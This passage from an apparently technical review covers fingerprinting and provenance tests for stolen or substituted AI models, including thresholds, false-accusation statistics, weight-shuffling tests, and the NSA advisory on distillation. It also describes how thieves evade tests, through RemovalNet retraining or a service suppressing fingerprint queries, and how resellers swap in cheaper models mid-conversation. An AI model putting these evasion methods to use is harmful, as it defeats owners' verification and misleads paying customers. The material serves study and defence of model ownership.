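Even the ranking of the methods differs between studies. ZeroPrint clearly outperformed TRAP in Wu and colleagues' tests, but TRAP did better on two of the three chat models in Yang and colleagues' tests. TOPF's results could vary just as much, and its developers describe a high score as supporting evidence of ownership, not proof.

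### The effect of conversation history

*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, November 2026) showed that when a language model continues a conversation that another model began, it takes on some of the other model's style. This contradicts an assumption behind all these methods, that a model's recognisable traits stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Tian studied companies that resell access to expensive models. A dishonest reseller could answer the first four turns of a conversation with the model the customer paid for and the rest with a cheaper one. The customer's software resends the whole conversation at every turn, so later turns cost more. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, switching after the fourth turn cut the reseller's bill by 52 to 61 percent.

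A classifier trained to recognise models by their writing detected Claude Haiku 87 percent of the time when Haiku had written the whole conversation. When Haiku took over from Claude Sonnet partway through, the rate fell to 54 percent. For a DeepSeek model replacing Sonnet, it fell from 97 to 72 percent. Retraining the classifier on conversations with a switch raised the rates to 62 percent for Haiku and 83 percent for the DeepSeek model, but it did not help with a substitute missing from the training data.

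Across ten pairs of models, the switch raised the classifier's log-odds for the earlier model by an average of 6.5, which multiplies the odds by more than 600. To find the cause, Tian rewrote the earlier turns and left the next question unchanged. Paraphrasing those turns with another model removed between two fifths and two thirds of the effect. Rewriting them in a third model's style moved the new answers towards that model. The substitute was therefore imitating the style of the earlier turns rather than copying their text. The effect was still present six turns after the switch.

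A long history also changes a model's answers when the model has written the whole conversation itself. Some tests ask a model to flip a coin or pick a random number, because each model has its own favourites. In a fresh chat, Gemma-3-27B picked 3 as its random digit 94 percent of the time. After a long conversation, it picked 7 in 77 percent of cases. A test of this kind, set to flag 5 percent of honest fresh chats, flagged Gemma in every long conversation, Sonnet in 28 percent and Haiku in 34 percent. A more general statistical test, which checks whether two sets of answers come from the same model, wrongly rejected each of the nine models Tian tried between 55 and 100 percent of the time.

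### Comparing answers to the same history

Tian's remedy, LINEUP, compares the suspect's reply with replies that the genuine model gives to exactly the same conversation. The tester sends the conversation to the genuine model's official service $m$ times and scores all the replies for how much they resemble that model's writing. If $k$ of the genuine replies score lower than the suspect's, and no scores are tied, the suspect's rank is

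$$u = \frac{k + V}{m + 1}$$

where $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the suspect is the genuine model with the same settings, its reply is just another draw from the same source and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The rank $u$ is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, even if the scoring method is poor. A low $u$ suggests a substitute.

One turn is rarely enough. With four genuine replies, a suspect's reply that scores below all of them has $u = V/5$, which is under 0.05 only a quarter of the time. LINEUP therefore combines several turns using Fisher's statistic:

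$$F = -2\sum_t \ln u_t$$

For four turns, $F$ exceeds 15.5 in only 5 percent of honest sessions. If $u$ is 0.1 at every turn, $F$ is 18.4 and the tester rejects the suspect. If one of the four values is 0.5 instead, $F$ is 15.2, which is slightly too low for the tester to reject the suspect.

Tian tested LINEUP with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the genuine models, each with three substitutes. After four turns with four genuine replies each, it detected 81 percent of the substitutions and wrongly rejected 5.6 percent of honest sessions. The 16 extra replies cost about 45 cents for Sonnet. They have to come from about the same time as the suspect's, since providers change their services. When Tian collected the genuine replies two to four days later, LINEUP rejected three of 24 honest Sonnet sessions.

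LINEUP tests whether a service is running a particular model, so it could also reject a fine-tuned copy, which an owner would want to identify as derived from their model. But owners can use its method of comparing models given the same conversation history with other fingerprints. If a suspect model is available only inside an application that adds a long history to every question, an owner who knows that history can give it to the protected model and the independent models too. Otherwise, a difference caused by the history could look like a difference between models.

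## Turning a suspect's responses into a verdict

The verifier measures how closely the suspect model fits the fingerprint, then applies a rule that turns this score into a verdict. The same score can mean different things for different fingerprints. On CIFAR-10, a matching rate of 40 percent would be strong evidence with IPGuard but no evidence with conferrable examples, because independent models match those far more often. Any decision rule therefore depends on an estimate of how independent models score.

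### Decision rules

The simplest rule compares the matching rate with a threshold. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe a stricter version that counts a response only if it is also wrong for the input:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[S(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } y_i \neq f(x_i)\big]$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the correct label, and the bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

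A hypothesis test calculates how often an independent model would produce a result at least as extreme as the suspect's. Dataset inference and LINEUP both use this kind of test. The verifier can then choose an error rate directly, but that rate holds only if independent models behave as the test assumes, and some did not in the case of dataset inference.

The verifier can also check whether the suspect is closer to the protected model than to a set of reference models, as TOPF does for language models. But one of these models has to be the closest, and for an independent suspect it may happen to be the protected one. This rule therefore still needs a threshold for how much closer is enough.

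### Training a network to decide

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *MetaV*, trained a neural network to make the decision. They wanted a method that also works for models that predict quantities or generate images, which have no class labels to match and no decision boundary. The owner sends $N$ test inputs to the suspect $S$, joins the outputs into one long list, and gives the list to a second network, the verifier $V$:

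$$(p_-, p_+) = V\big(S(x_1) \oplus \cdots \oplus S(x_N)\big)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means joining lists end to end. The two outputs add up to 1, and the verdict is "derived" if $p_+$ exceeds a chosen threshold.

To train the verifier, the owner makes derived models by pruning, fine-tuning, partly retraining and distilling the protected model. The independent models are small networks that the owner trains on the same data, public models fine-tuned on similar data, and unrelated public models. Training then adjusts the test inputs and the verifier's weights together so that $p_+$ is high for the derived models and low for the independent ones. In a test with a ResNet-18 that diagnoses skin cancer, MetaV correctly classified all 70 suspects.

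A verifier this flexible needs many example models. With 100 test inputs and 100 classes, it receives 10,000 numbers. A first layer of 100 neurons would then have a million weights, and the owner might have only a few dozen models to train them on.

In the LiteGuard experiments, Yang and colleagues allowed each method only one trained model of each kind. MetaV's AUC on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.676, below IPGuard's 0.708, while LiteGuard reached 0.936. Each of LiteGuard's verifiers takes a weighted sum of the suspect's outputs for one test input and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. For a classifier with 100 classes, each verifier has only 100 weights. The final score is the average of the verifiers' scores over all the inputs.

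To isolate the verifier's effect, the researchers swapped the two methods' verifiers. MetaV's AUC rose from 0.676 to 0.793 with LiteGuard's small verifiers, while LiteGuard's fell from 0.936 to 0.809 with MetaV's large one. Adding test inputs also made MetaV worse beyond a certain point, whereas LiteGuard kept improving. The comparison puts MetaV at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for much larger collections of models.

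The value of $p_+$ depends on which models the owner trained the verifier on, and in what proportions, so it is not necessarily the probability that the suspect is derived. If the owner accused every suspect with a $p_+$ of 0.9, the share of correct accusations may not be 90%.

### Setting the threshold

Liu and colleagues compare three ways for a judge to set the threshold. The judge can train several independent models and take the highest score among them, or make several copies of the protected model and take the lowest score among those. The "mixed" threshold averages the scores of both groups. For conferrable examples, these were the results in percent:

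| Threshold | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ten classes) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest independent model | 28 | 14 | 21 |
| Mixed | 57.5 | 30 | 28.5 |
| Lowest extracted copy | 87 | 46 | 36 |

The 28 percent threshold favours the owner. A thief would have to alter a stolen CIFAR-10 model heavily to get below it, but an honest developer's model might exceed it. The 87 percent threshold favours any suspect, including a thief, who can get below it by changing the answers to only 14 of 100 test inputs. A suspect that matches on 60 inputs counts as derived under the two lower thresholds and as independent under the highest. Liu and colleagues consider the mixed threshold the most sensible in practice.

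All three depend on which models the judge happens to train. Suppose the judge trains ten independent models, and an honest suspect comes from the same population. Each of the eleven models is equally likely to have the highest score, so the suspect has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9 percent, of outscoring the other ten. The judge would need 99 models to reduce this chance to 1 percent.

The 87 percent figure also depends on how the researchers made the copies. They fine-tuned the protected model on its own answers, which produces copies very similar to the original. Including distilled models, which usually match the original less closely, would probably have lowered the threshold.

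Liu and colleagues want the judge to fix one threshold before receiving any claims and to apply it to everyone. This stops the judge from adjusting the threshold to reach a preferred verdict, but the judge must then set it using a different protected model from the one in dispute. The table shows how much the right value can vary between tasks, and it can also vary between experiments on the same task. In Lukas and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, independent models matched on more than half of the conferrable examples, so a threshold of 28 percent would have wrongly classified them all as copies.

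Thresholds for language models need the same kind of calibration. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a fingerprint made of binary choices, each recording which of two tokens the protected model prefers after a given prompt. Even a suspect that answered at random would match about half of these choices. The method therefore sets its threshold based on how often a separate set of independent models match the fingerprint.

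### Why more test inputs may not reduce false accusations

Suppose a fingerprint has 100 test inputs, and an independent model matches each one with a chance of 10 percent. If the matches are independent of each other, the chance of 30 or more is

$$\sum_{m=30}^{100} \binom{100}{m}\, 0.1^m\, 0.9^{100-m} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-8}$$

This probability, about one in 41 million, assumes that every independent model has the same 10 percent chance of matching on each input and that a match on one input doesn't change the chance of a match on the next. Real models break these assumptions because a network that shares the protected model's training data and architecture may also share many of its errors, and so match on many inputs at once.

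Suppose instead that 98 percent of independent models match at a rate of 10 percent and the other 2 percent at a rate of 40 percent. The table shows how often models in each group reach a threshold of 30 percent.

| Test inputs | Ordinary independent models flagged | Similar independent models flagged | Overall false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1% | 87% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0.000002% | 98.5% | 2.0% |
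| 1,000 | Practically 0 | Practically 100% | 2.0% |

Beyond 100 inputs, the false positive rate hardly changes. Extra inputs measure each model's matching rate more precisely, but the similar models' true rate really is above the threshold. If $p$ is a model's true matching rate and $\alpha$ the measured one, the variance of $\alpha$ across independent models is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\alpha) = \frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{n} + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

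The first term comes from the random choice of test inputs and shrinks as $n$ grows. The second comes from real differences between models and doesn't depend on $n$. In this example, the second term is already almost twice the first at 100 inputs.

With 100 inputs, raising the threshold to 50 percent would cut the false positive rate to about 0.05 percent, but the test would miss derived models that match on 30 to 49 inputs. The verifier would only know to raise the threshold after finding some of the similar independent models. These are rare enough that a random sample of 120 independent models has a 9 percent chance of containing none of them.

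### How many independent models a test needs

The false positive rate is a statement about models, so its precision depends on how many independent models the researchers tested. AnaFP's evaluation used 120, which is more than most. Suppose a method flags none of 120 independent models. If its true false positive rate is $r$, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^{120}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

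$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/120} \approx 0.025$$

The test therefore shows only that the method wrongly accuses fewer than about one in 40 independent models. With ten independent models, as in IPGuard's ImageNet test, the upper bound on this rate is 26 percent. Even if all 70 suspects in MetaV's skin cancer test had been independent, the bound with no false alarms would have been 4.2 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent takes 299 independent models without a false alarm, and 0.1 percent takes almost 3,000.

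Rates above zero are uncertain too. If a method flags four of 120 independent models, its measured false positive rate is 3.3 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 8 percent.

These calculations treat the tested models as a random sample of the independent models that could be accused. But researchers usually train the test models on standard data sets or download popular models. A real suspect may be much more similar to the protected model, and no amount of testing on less similar models would show how often such a suspect gets flagged.

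### How often an accusation is right

For one DeepSeek model, TOPF detected 92.6 percent of derived models at a false positive rate of 3 percent. Suppose an owner uses a test with these rates to check 10,000 models on a public website, and 100 of them are derived. The test would flag about 93 of the derived models and 297 of the 9,900 independent ones, so only about 24 percent of the 390 flagged models would be derived.

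In general, if a share $\pi$ of the suspects is derived, $t$ is the detection rate and $r$ is the false positive rate, the share of correct accusations is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) r}$$

| Share of suspects that are derived | Correct accusations at a 3% false positive rate | Correct accusations at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 90% |
| 10% | 77% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

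The same result is much stronger evidence if the owner already had good reason to suspect the model, such as a leaked file or a burst of suspicious queries. But if the owner picked the suspect because its answers looked similar, the honest models that come under suspicion will be unusually similar to the protected model, and more than 3 percent of them may fail the test.

If a second test had the same error rates as the first and the two tests' errors were unrelated, a positive result on both would raise the share of correct accusations from 24 to about 91 percent. Two tests that compare written answers might both wrongly flag the same model, so comparing weights would be a better second test if the owner can get access to them.

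A method can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at the low false positive rates that matter here. Suppose there are 100 derived and 100 independent models. Method A scores five independent models highest, then all the derived models, then the other 95 independent ones, which gives an AUC of 0.95. Method B scores 90 derived models highest, then all the independent models, then the other ten derived ones, which gives an AUC of 0.90. At a false positive rate of 3 percent, method A detects none of the derived models and method B detects 90 percent of them. The AUC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100 percent, so those below 3 percent get only 3 percent of the weight.

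Yang and colleagues therefore also reported TOPF's partial AUC, which covers only false positive rates up to 5 percent and is rescaled so that a perfect score is still 1. For the DeepSeek model, the simple probability baseline had a higher ordinary AUC than either TOPF or LLMmap, but its partial AUC was the lowest of the three, at 0.727, compared with 0.962 for TOPF and 0.877 for LLMmap.

### Testing provenance with control models

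*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) combines relative closeness with a hypothesis test. The tester sends $T$ short random prompts to the suspect, the protected model and several *control models*, which are independent models with similar abilities. The tester avoids prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". The similarity between two models is the share of prompts for which both produce the same next token.

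For each control model, the tester calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing such a large difference in similarity if the suspect were no closer to the protected model than to that control. The verdict is "derived" only if the suspect is significantly closer to the protected model than to every control. Because each comparison adds a chance of error, the test uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With three controls and an overall error limit of 0.05, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2, and the largest at most 0.05.

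Suppose the suspect agrees with the protected model on 480 of 1,000 prompts and with three controls on 420, 300 and 250. The difference between 48 and 42 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which gives a p-value of 0.0035. The p-values for the other two controls are far smaller, so the verdict is "derived".

The guarantee limits to 5 percent the chance that an unlucky draw of prompts will lead the tester to wrongly conclude that the suspect is closer to the protected model than to the controls. To conclude that the suspect was derived from the protected model, the tester must also assume that derived models stay unusually similar to their parents and that the controls show how similar independent models can be. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot put a mathematical limit on errors from either assumption. For example, two independently developed medical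 models may give similar answers because they cover the same subject, and general-purpose controls would make that similarity look suspicious.

More prompts can therefore cause more false accusations. Suppose an independent suspect would agree with the protected model on 43 percent of all possible prompts and with the closest control on 42 percent. With 1,000 prompts, a measured difference of one percentage point has a p-value of 0.33. With 30,000 prompts, the p-value is 0.007, and the test would classify the suspect as derived because of a trivial difference.

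Nikolić and colleagues saw this effect when they tested two collections of models from Hugging Face, one with 100 derived models and the other with 383. *Precision* is the share of accusations that are right, and *recall* is the share of derived models detected. In the larger collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56 to 77 percent but lowered precision from 95 to 92 percent. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95 percent and recall 80 to 90 percent across the two collections. Most of the models in both collections were derived, so precision would be lower on a website where derived models are rare.

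In these tests, the tester had to find the correct parent among all the original models. When the tester instead named one suspected parent in advance, which is closer to an owner's situation, precision was almost 100 percent.

The choice of controls greatly affected precision. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 percent in the smaller collection of general-purpose models and below 10 percent in the larger one, which also included specialised medical and programming models. A coding model therefore needs other coding models as controls.

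Choosing prompts on which the known models disagree cut the number needed from 3,000 to 500 with about the same accuracy. But prompts chosen this way are not a random sample, so the statistical guarantee no longer applies. The test also assumes that the suspect's developer is not trying to evade it. *Stemma* (2026), which proposes another black-box provenance test for language models, makes the same assumption.

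### Exact tests on the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger guarantee when both models' weights are available. It tests whether the models began training from separate sets of random weights.

One method uses the fact that training could just as well have produced a layer's neurons in any other order. If the suspect was trained independently, the protected model's neurons should match the suspect's no better in their actual order than in a random one. In a fine-tuned copy, the 17th neuron still descends from the protected model's 17th neuron, so the actual order matches much better.

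The tester measures the similarity between the two models' weights, shuffles the protected model's neurons $T$ times, and measures the similarity again each time. Apart from ties, the p-value is

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled versions at least as similar as the original}}{T + 1}$$

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. To get much smaller p-values without millions of shuffles, Zhu and colleagues pair each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other and test whether the pairs follow the original order. They combine the results from all the layers using Fisher's method, which LINEUP also uses.

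These p-values are exact if the protected model's random starting weights don't favour any position in a layer and its training treats all neurons alike. Standard training methods meet both conditions, but training with a different learning rate for each position would not. The suspect doesn't have to meet any conditions, so an owner can trust a low p-value without trusting the suspect's developer. A similar shuffle would have exposed the misleading figure in the Solar dispute, because it would have barely lowered the cosine similarity between the LayerNorm weights.

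Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. All 69 related pairs had p-values close to zero, even when one model had trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The test also showed that the model leaked from Mistral in January 2024 was related to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

The decision rule mattered as much as the measurement. Earlier researchers had found the plain distance between two models' weights unreliable, because some related pairs were further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues separated the two groups by comparing the same distance with its values after shuffling. Comparing the models' output probabilities did not work, because by that measure Code Llama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than the independent model Amber was.

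A low p-value shows that two models have some weights with a common origin, but not that the suspect descends from the protected model. Both could be fine-tuned versions of a third model, or the protected model could be the copy. A high p-value does not clear the suspect either. A distilled model starts from new random weights, so the test correctly classifies its weights as independent, even though an owner would still consider the model derived from theirs. A thief can also shuffle the neurons of a stolen copy, after which a high p-value is not evidence of innocence.

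Zhu and colleagues offer a second test for shuffled copies and models with different architectures. In many language models, each feed-forward neuron has two sets of input weights, and a thief who moves the neuron has to move both. The tester pairs up the two models' neurons twice, using the activations from a different set of weights each time, and checks whether the pairings agree. They should agree for a shuffled copy, but only by chance for an independent model. The test can also identify which layers of a smaller model came from a larger one, as it did for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

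This second test has no proven error rate. Its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. But the 21 models belong to only six families, which can be paired in 15 ways, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. For two models trained separately on the same data, the test gave 0.027 at one of four checkpoints, which would count as a false positive at the usual limit of 0.05. An investigator can use a much stricter limit, such as one in a million, because all the related pairs in the main experiment had values far below that.

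## How changes to a stolen model affect verification

Every decision rule relies on derived models scoring higher than independent ones, and whether they do depends on how the thief has changed the model since copying it. Some changes affect almost every weight but hardly alter the model's answers to the test inputs. Distillation can remove most of the evidence even if the thief isn't trying to hide anything.

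### What each change does to a fingerprint

*Pruning* sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. Suppose the logit for A in the two-class example had a third term, $0.02x_3$. If $x_3$ is 1, removing this term changes the margin by 0.02, which is too little to change the answer at a test input with a margin of −0.2. Heavier pruning removes more terms, and as these changes add up, the answers tend to switch first at the inputs closest to the boundary.

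*Quantisation* rounds every weight. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the thief stores them with 8 bits, there are 256 possible values, about 0.0078 apart, so no weight moves by more than 0.004. For an artificial neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, the rounding errors could shift the sum by 3.9 in the worst case. But some errors are positive and others negative, so they mostly cancel. The standard deviation of one rounding error is the spacing divided by $\sqrt{12}$, which makes the typical shift

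$$\sqrt{1000} \times \frac{0.0078}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.07$$

If the weights are random and evenly spread, the sum is typically about 18, so this is a change of less than half a percent. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values, and the typical shift is 1.2, or almost 7 percent. Coarse quantisation can therefore change the model's answers on test inputs close to the boundary.

*Fine-tuning* adjusts the stolen weights in small steps to fit new training examples. The test inputs are not among those examples, so the model's answers to them change only as a side effect, and usually slowly.

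*Adversarial training* is more of a threat to fingerprints made of slightly altered images, because it trains the copy to keep the same label when an image is slightly altered. In the two-class example, the protected model labels (2.2, 1.2) as A and the test input (1.9, 0.9) as B. If the thief trains the copy to label everything within 0.5 of (2.2, 1.2) as A, the copy also labels the test input as A, because that input is 0.42 away.

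*Merging* averages the weights of several models, usually ones with a common ancestor. The merged model tends to keep traits that all its parents share, but it dilutes traits found in only one parent. At (1.9, 0.9), the protected model's margin for A is −0.20, and independent model 1 from the earlier example has a margin of 0.20. Averaging the weights of these simple classifiers also averages their margins, so an equal merger has a margin of 0 and may or may not match the protected model. If the protected model contributes 70 percent, the margin is −0.08 and the merged model still matches. Such dilution may explain why TOPF gave a merged DeepSeek model a lower score than most independent models.

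### Results for seven kinds of change

Yang and colleagues measured how well AnaFP and six other methods detected each kind of altered CIFAR-10 classifier. They pruned between 10 and 90 percent of the weights without retraining. For fine-tuning, they trained the copies for another 200 passes through the data. They also combined changes, for example by adding random noise to every weight before fine-tuning. The table gives the AUC for each kind of change.

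| Method | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Adversarial training | Noise, then fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Distillation | Pruning, then distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.989 | 0.756 | 0.689 |
| ADV-TRA | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.742 | 0.895 | 0.857 | 0.660 | 0.633 |
| Universal perturbation | 1.000 | 0.868 | 0.783 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.625 |
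| GMFIP | 0.999 | 0.779 | 0.711 | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.591 | 0.601 |
| AKH | 0.999 | 0.848 | 0.627 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.616 | 0.636 |
| IPGuard | 0.999 | 0.741 | 0.616 | 0.679 | 0.671 | 0.559 | 0.596 |
| MarginFinger | 1.000 | 0.658 | 0.672 | 0.586 | 0.638 | 0.554 | 0.543 |

Every method detected the pruned copies almost perfectly, so the pruning test does little to show which method is best. The methods differed more on other tasks, such as CIFAR-100, where the AUC for pruned copies ranged from 0.737 for MarginFinger to 0.963 for AnaFP.

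The methods' results differed much more after fine-tuning and adversarial training. AnaFP starts from images that the protected model classifies with a large margin, so its test inputs probably differ from those images by more than the small alterations used in adversarial training. That may be why it did much better than IPGuard. But AKH's AUC also fell, to 0.627, even though its test inputs are unaltered images that the protected model misclassifies. Further training may have corrected some of those mistakes.

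AnaFP had an advantage over some of its rivals because the model's owner uses fine-tuned and distilled copies of the model to position the test inputs. IPGuard uses no such copies. This can't fully explain AnaFP's lead, because none of the copies had adversarial training.

A method's overall AUC depends on the mix of changes in the test. If the test includes equal numbers of models with each kind of change, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for the individual kinds. On CIFAR-100, AnaFP's AUC averaged 0.952 across five kinds of change but was 0.596 for distillation, which gave an overall AUC of 0.893. If half of the derived models had been distilled, the overall AUC would have been 0.774.

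### Why distillation is the hardest change to detect

A distilled model usually inherits no weights. If $Q$ is the set of inputs that the thief sends to the protected model $P$, training the new network $S$ means minimising

$$\sum_{x \in Q} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x), S(x)\big)$$

This makes the two models' outputs similar on the inputs in $Q$. The owner's test inputs are not in $Q$, so nothing directly makes the models agree on them.

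Suppose the thief sends (3, 2) and (1.2, 0.8) to the two-class classifier and receives the labels A and B. Independent model 1 gives the same two labels, so training a copy on these answers could just as easily produce model 1's boundary as the protected model's. A distilled copy with model 1's boundary would not match the protected model's label at (1.9, 0.9).

A thief learns more from probabilities than from labels. A probability of 0.88 for class A means the margin is $\ln(0.88/0.12)$, or about 2. This classifier's margin depends on only three numbers, so the thief could calculate the whole boundary from three such answers, as long as the inputs do not lie on one line. The copy would then match at every test input. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and a curved boundary, so even many thousands of answers leave the boundary's exact position uncertain. Yang and colleagues trained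 their distilled copies on full probabilities, but AnaFP's AUC was still only 0.756.

At one threshold, AnaFP detected 80 percent of the distilled copies but wrongly flagged 22 percent of independent models. ADV-TRA detected 75 percent and wrongly flagged 27 percent, while IPGuard detected 58 percent and wrongly flagged 46 percent. If half of all suspects were distilled copies, 78 percent of accusations based on AnaFP would be correct, but that share would fall below 4 percent if only 1 percent of suspects were copies.

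Pruning the model before distilling it lowered AnaFP's AUC further, to 0.689. The distilled network imitates a pruned copy that already differs from the protected model, so it can inherit those differences and add its own.

Another experiment suggests that losing the original weights affects verification more than training a copy to imitate the original does. In *RemovalNet*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) made distilled copies that started from the stolen weights and also learned from the original's internal activations. On CIFAR-10, these copies gave the expected label for 88.5 percent of IPGuard's test inputs, the same share as fine-tuned copies. In Yang and colleagues' test, where the distilled copies did not reuse the weights, IPGuard performed close to chance.

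Other fingerprinting methods could exceed the AUC of 0.756. Yang and colleagues did not test conferrable examples or sample correlation, and sample correlation detected most distilled classifiers in Godinot and colleagues' comparison.

### The distillation accusations against Chinese companies

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges.

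The agencies mostly cite evidence about access and traffic. They describe how the companies sent requests through cloud providers and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They also list the models each company used and the abilities it wanted to copy. For example, they say Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

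This evidence concerns how the companies collected training data. The agencies cite no fingerprint test of a finished model in their summary or in their accounts of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun.

Some dates in the account are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025, and R1 came out in January of that year. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates they give still do not fit.

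The companies' own complaints rest on similar evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic counted exchanges and fraudulent accounts, and Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. When American officials accused Moonshot of distillation that summer, researchers objected that there was no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

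DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral, commonly used technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

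Traffic records can show that a company collected a model's answers, but not how much those answers contributed to a finished product. A fingerprint test could help show this, but it would be difficult to apply. Each accused company allegedly used several American models, so its finished model might mix their traits. Comparing weights would not help with a distilled model, even if its weights are public.

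Similar answers could also arise innocently, because the outputs of popular models circulate on the internet and a developer may train on them without querying those models. For these reasons, the lack of fingerprint evidence in the advisory is weak evidence that the companies are innocent.

### Removing a fingerprint from a classifier

A thief who expects a fingerprint test can also train the copy specifically to fail it. Yao and colleagues' method, RemovalNet, trains a stolen classifier to keep giving the right answers while its internal activations and decision boundary move away from the original's. The thief can do this without knowing the owner's test inputs.

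Yao and colleagues tested this against IPGuard, ModelDiff, Zest and DeepJudge, which compares the outputs of internal layers. They made ten copies for each task, and none of the methods they could apply detected any of them. The table shows the results for IPGuard, as percentages, when the thief had a small part of the original training data.

| Task | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: after removal | Matching rate: fine-tuned copies | Matching rate: after removal | Matching rate: independent models | Threshold |
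|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 88.5 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| Traffic signs | 92.3 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 25.1 | 24.2 | 47.2 |
| Skin lesions | 98.8 | 97.3 | 90.2 | 16.4 | 3.5 | 40.5 |
| Faces: gender | 97.7 | 94.2 | 97.6 | 29.9 | 3.9 | 41.0 |
| Faces: smiling | 92.5 | 90.7 | 97.8 | 21.5 | 1.6 | 40.5 |
| ImageNet | 71.1 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |

Removing the fingerprint lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning of half the layers also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, to 88.2 percent, but left the fingerprint almost intact. When the thief had only similar images from other collections, the largest drop in accuracy was on skin lesions, to 94.4 percent.

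The attack also needed only about 400 images and 1,000 training steps, and it used up to 85 percent less computation than advanced methods of model extraction.

The fingerprints partly survived in some cases. On the two face tasks, the altered copies still matched on 22 to 30 percent of the test inputs, while independent models matched on 2 to 4 percent. The copies went undetected partly because the threshold was about 41 percent. A threshold of 10 percent would probably have caught most of them. But Yao and colleagues set their thresholds using reference models similar to the protected one, so a much lower threshold could have led to false accusations. On ImageNet and traffic signs, the altered copies and independent models matched at almost the same rates, so no threshold would have helped much.

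The four fingerprinting methods that RemovalNet defeated are all older than AnaFP. Yang and colleagues tested AnaFP against seven kinds of change, but none was a removal attack like RemovalNet, so their results do not show whether AnaFP would withstand one. There is some evidence that removal is harder for language models, since the copy became unusable when Zhang and colleagues trained it further to evade REEF. But RemovalNet shows that a more elaborate training objective can succeed on classifiers.

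### Evading the test at a language-model service

A thief who offers a stolen language model as an online service can evade a fingerprint without retraining the model, by refusing suspicious questions or altering suspicious answers. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of evasion against ten black-box schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* They assumed that the thief has the model's weights and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but does not know the owner's secret choices. They also assumed that the thief has no other model of the same quality, because a thief who had one would have little reason to steal this one.

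Most of the ten schemes are watermarks, typically replies that the model has memorised for certain questions. A model often gives these replies with unusually high confidence, so the service can recognise and suppress them while leaving most other answers unchanged.

ProFLingo and RoFL do not change the model. Like TRAP, they rely on strings of tokens that look like gibberish, which the service can detect and reject without affecting ordinary users.

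The table shows results for seven of the schemes. The failure rate is the share of the owner's test questions that no longer produce a match. The loss of performance is relative to the unaltered model's average score on four standard tests of instruction following, mathematics, science and factual knowledge.

| Scheme | What the owner tests for | Failure rate | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
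| Instructional Fingerprinting | Set reply to a secret message | 100% | Under 5% |
| Perinucleus | Unlikely answers to ordinary questions | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain&Hash | Random words in reply to unusual questions | 95% | Under 6% |
| FPEdit | Short phrases added by editing selected weights | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | Invented facts about fictional novels | About 95% (Qwen), 70% (Llama) | Very small |
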